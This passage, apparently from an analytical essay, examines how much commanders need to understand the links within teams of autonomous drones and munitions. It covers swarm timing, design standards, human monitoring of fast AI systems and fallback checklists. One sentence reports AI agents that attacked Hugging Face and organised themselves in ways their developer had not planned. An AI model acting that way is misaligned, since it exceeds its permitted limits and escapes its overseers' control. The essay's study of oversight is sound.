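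Each robot in a swarm adjusts to its neighbours, so an order to change direction takes time to spread through the group. If a second order arrives halfway through, some robots are still following the first pattern and pass on misleading cues to the rest. The swarm may then split up or take a long time to settle.

Let *w* be how long the commander waits before giving the order, and *s*(*w*) how long the swarm then needs to carry it out. The total time is

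*T*(*w*) = *w* + *s*(*w*).

Waiting helps as long as each extra second of waiting shortens *s* by more than a second. Suppose the ten survey drones are halfway through a turn when the commander wants them to form a line. If the commander gives the order at once, the drones scatter and take 90 seconds to form the line. If the commander waits 30 seconds for them to finish turning, they take only 20 more, for a total of 50. If the commander waits 60 seconds, they still take 20, and the total rises to 80.

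A later study by Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), tested whether people can learn this. Participants decided when to tell a simulated swarm to change from one shape to another, and they learned to give the command at close to the best possible time. A display that made the swarm's progress towards agreement easier to see helped them.

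People apparently don't need to know every link between the robots to get the timing right. They need a visible sign of whether the swarm has settled, which is much less to learn. But changing a swarm's shape in a simulation is simpler than doing it in combat. A commander who sees the section come under fire can't always wait for the drones to finish a turn, and may be better off with a ragged line of drones now than a neat one later.

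Some orders should never wait, whatever state the swarm is in, such as an order to stop when two drones are about to hit the relay vehicle. Designers could therefore give the swarm a stop command that works in the middle of any manoeuvre, and show the commander when the swarm is ready for other orders.

### Leaving the links to the designers

Engineers could reply that understanding these links is their job, because they have the drawings, the test results and months to think, while the commander is short of information, time and sleep. If a dangerous combination is known in advance, preventing it by design is better than warning a tired officer about it. A Patriot system that required a separate order to fire, even in automatic mode, would have protected the Hornet whether or not anybody remembered how the mode worked. But it might also have responded too slowly to a barrage of missiles.

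This objection holds for hazards that a designer can foresee, but the designer of one machine often doesn't know what else will be in the team. The two munitions in CNAS's example came from different manufacturers, and the commander made them a team by sending both, because they were the only ones available. No engineer was there, so the commander had to know that the munitions had no common way of resolving conflicts.

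Armies can reduce such surprises. CNAS recommends behavioural standards for how autonomous machines act around one another, similar to the common procedures human crews follow. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines exchange messages. CNAS also recommends that the services give someone authority over compatibility early in development, and that they share simulation tools so engineers can test their machines with one another's before combining them into a team.

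The Pentagon may soon have a headquarters that could hold that authority. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single command, with an initial capability by October 1, 2027. The command's approved mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry". The memo's description of that mission stresses speed, scale and low cost, and doesn't mention common standards of behaviour.

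Standards would reduce how much the commander has to learn, but they would not remove the need to learn. An engineer can specify that two munitions must agree before they strike, but which units are nearby and whether a particular hill is worth the risk of hitting friendly troops depend on the operation.

### Machines that act before anyone can respond

Speed is a more serious problem for the fourth premise, because a commander may understand every link and still have no time to use that understanding. American doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. It adds that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every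 decision and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

Monitoring gives a person limited power over a fast machine. If a program takes an action every two seconds and the person watching needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and react, the program will complete five actions before the person can stop it. Assaad also points out that a machine may miss its own deadline because it is waiting for a person, and that this becomes more likely as the number of machines grows.

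But a commander can use knowledge of these links before the machines start. The less time there is to intervene, the more has to be decided in advance, and those decisions also depend on the links. The Department of Defense directive partly works this way already. It requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and to stop or request further input if it can't.

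The commander of CNAS's two munitions could order them to act on the surveillance drone's identification, or to call off the strike if the machines' identifications differ. If the commander chooses neither rule, each munition follows its own logic, and one may attack a target that the other would spare. Calling off the strike protects friendly troops but gives the enemy an incentive to disguise a tank as an ambulance. The commander needs judgement to choose between these rules, but not fast reactions.

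Preparation can't cover every case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves in a way OpenAI had not planned for, so OpenAI could not have set a rule for that group. A general limit would have helped more, such as cutting off any group of agents that starts exchanging messages without permission.

The Tornado case also shows that speed is not the only problem. The crew had only about a minute, but that was long enough to wait and look again. They fired partly because their training had taught them to react early and trust the computer.

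### Swarms that look after themselves

A self-healing swarm seems not to need a commander who understands its links, and that is the reason for building one. A commander who learns which drones talk to each other may even be tempted to interfere. That can make matters worse because of neglect benevolence, the effect in which a swarm can do better if its operator waits before intervening.

This is mostly correct for the links *inside* the swarm. A swarm of 100 drones has 4,950 possible pairs. Nobody could follow them all or needs to, just as a general doesn't need to know which soldier in a platoon is carrying the spare batteries.

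The commander still depends on what the swarm does as a whole. The swarm may run out of spares while its map looks complete, or all ten drones may slow to walking pace because one has a weak motor. Self-healing doesn't help with either problem. Assaad accepts that the swarm and the people in the wider team need a common picture, even though the swarm builds its own.

Moving from single robots to self-managing groups therefore leaves a commander with fewer links to understand, but makes each remaining one more important. For the survey swarm, the commander may only need to know how many drones can fail before the map has a hole, how many have failed so far, and how to tell when the remaining drones have stopped making progress. An officer can learn this in an afternoon, but someone else must already have found the right numbers by testing the swarm until it failed.

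### How much is enough

Assaad asks commanders to understand a team's interdependencies but doesn't say how thoroughly. The requirement can't realistically be met for a large team if it covers every link, and almost everyone already meets it if it only means a general awareness that agents affect one another.

A workable standard lies between these. For each critical point, the commander should know that it exists, what sign would show that it is failing, and what the team does next. The survey team's list might look like this:

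| Critical point | Warning sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The only relay vehicle | Images stop arriving | The section halts in cover |
| At least eight working drones | The count falls to eight | Reduce the area before another drone fails |
| A drone watching the section's lane | The latest picture of the lane is over a minute old | Hold the advance |
| The program's flags | One drone's images produce most of the flags | Check that drone's images by eye |
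| The commander's radio | The section hears nothing at the agreed time | The sergeant takes command |

The third row shows how useful a warning sign can be. Suppose one mission in ten has an ambush in the lane. When a drone is watching, the program detects nine ambushes in ten and raises no false alarms. On the one mission in 20 when no drone is watching, the program flags nothing.

A commander who sees no flag and doesn't know whether the lane is being watched faces a 1.6% chance of an ambush. That figure is an average of about 1.1% with a drone overhead and 10% without one. About a third of unflagged ambushes happen on the one mission in 20 when no drone is watching. The commander could tell which situation applies from a display showing the age of the latest picture, without any explanation of how the drones divide up the area.

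Comstock and Krajewski describe the same limited need for information among people. In their example from the Marine Corps Gazette, teams in a coordinated squad clearing a house keep track of one another's progress, while teams in an uncoordinated squad are unsure which rooms the others have searched. Each team has to know which rooms are clear, but not how the others opened the doors.

The fallbacks deserve as much scrutiny as the critical points. A halt is safe for a section in cover but could be fatal on an open road. The driverless taxis that stopped in Wuhan left passengers in the middle of an elevated highway. A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the thing it replaces. If jamming cuts the commander's radio, it may also cut the sergeant's, so the sergeant could take command and still be unable to reach the drones.

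A short list leaves out whatever its writers overlooked, and a commander who trusts it too much may stop looking for anything else. A staff member who knows the fuller map and has time to study it can partly solve this, provided the commander knows when to ask. Commanders already rely on others in this way for artillery, medicine and the weather, but it makes the commander dependent on that person being awake and within reach.

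Whoever writes the list also needs authority to change the team. Suppose the relay vehicle has no backup and the section can't halt safely. Knowing this before launch helps only if the commander may ask for a second vehicle, choose another route or refuse the mission. Without any of these options, being told about the danger makes an officer no safer and much easier to blame.
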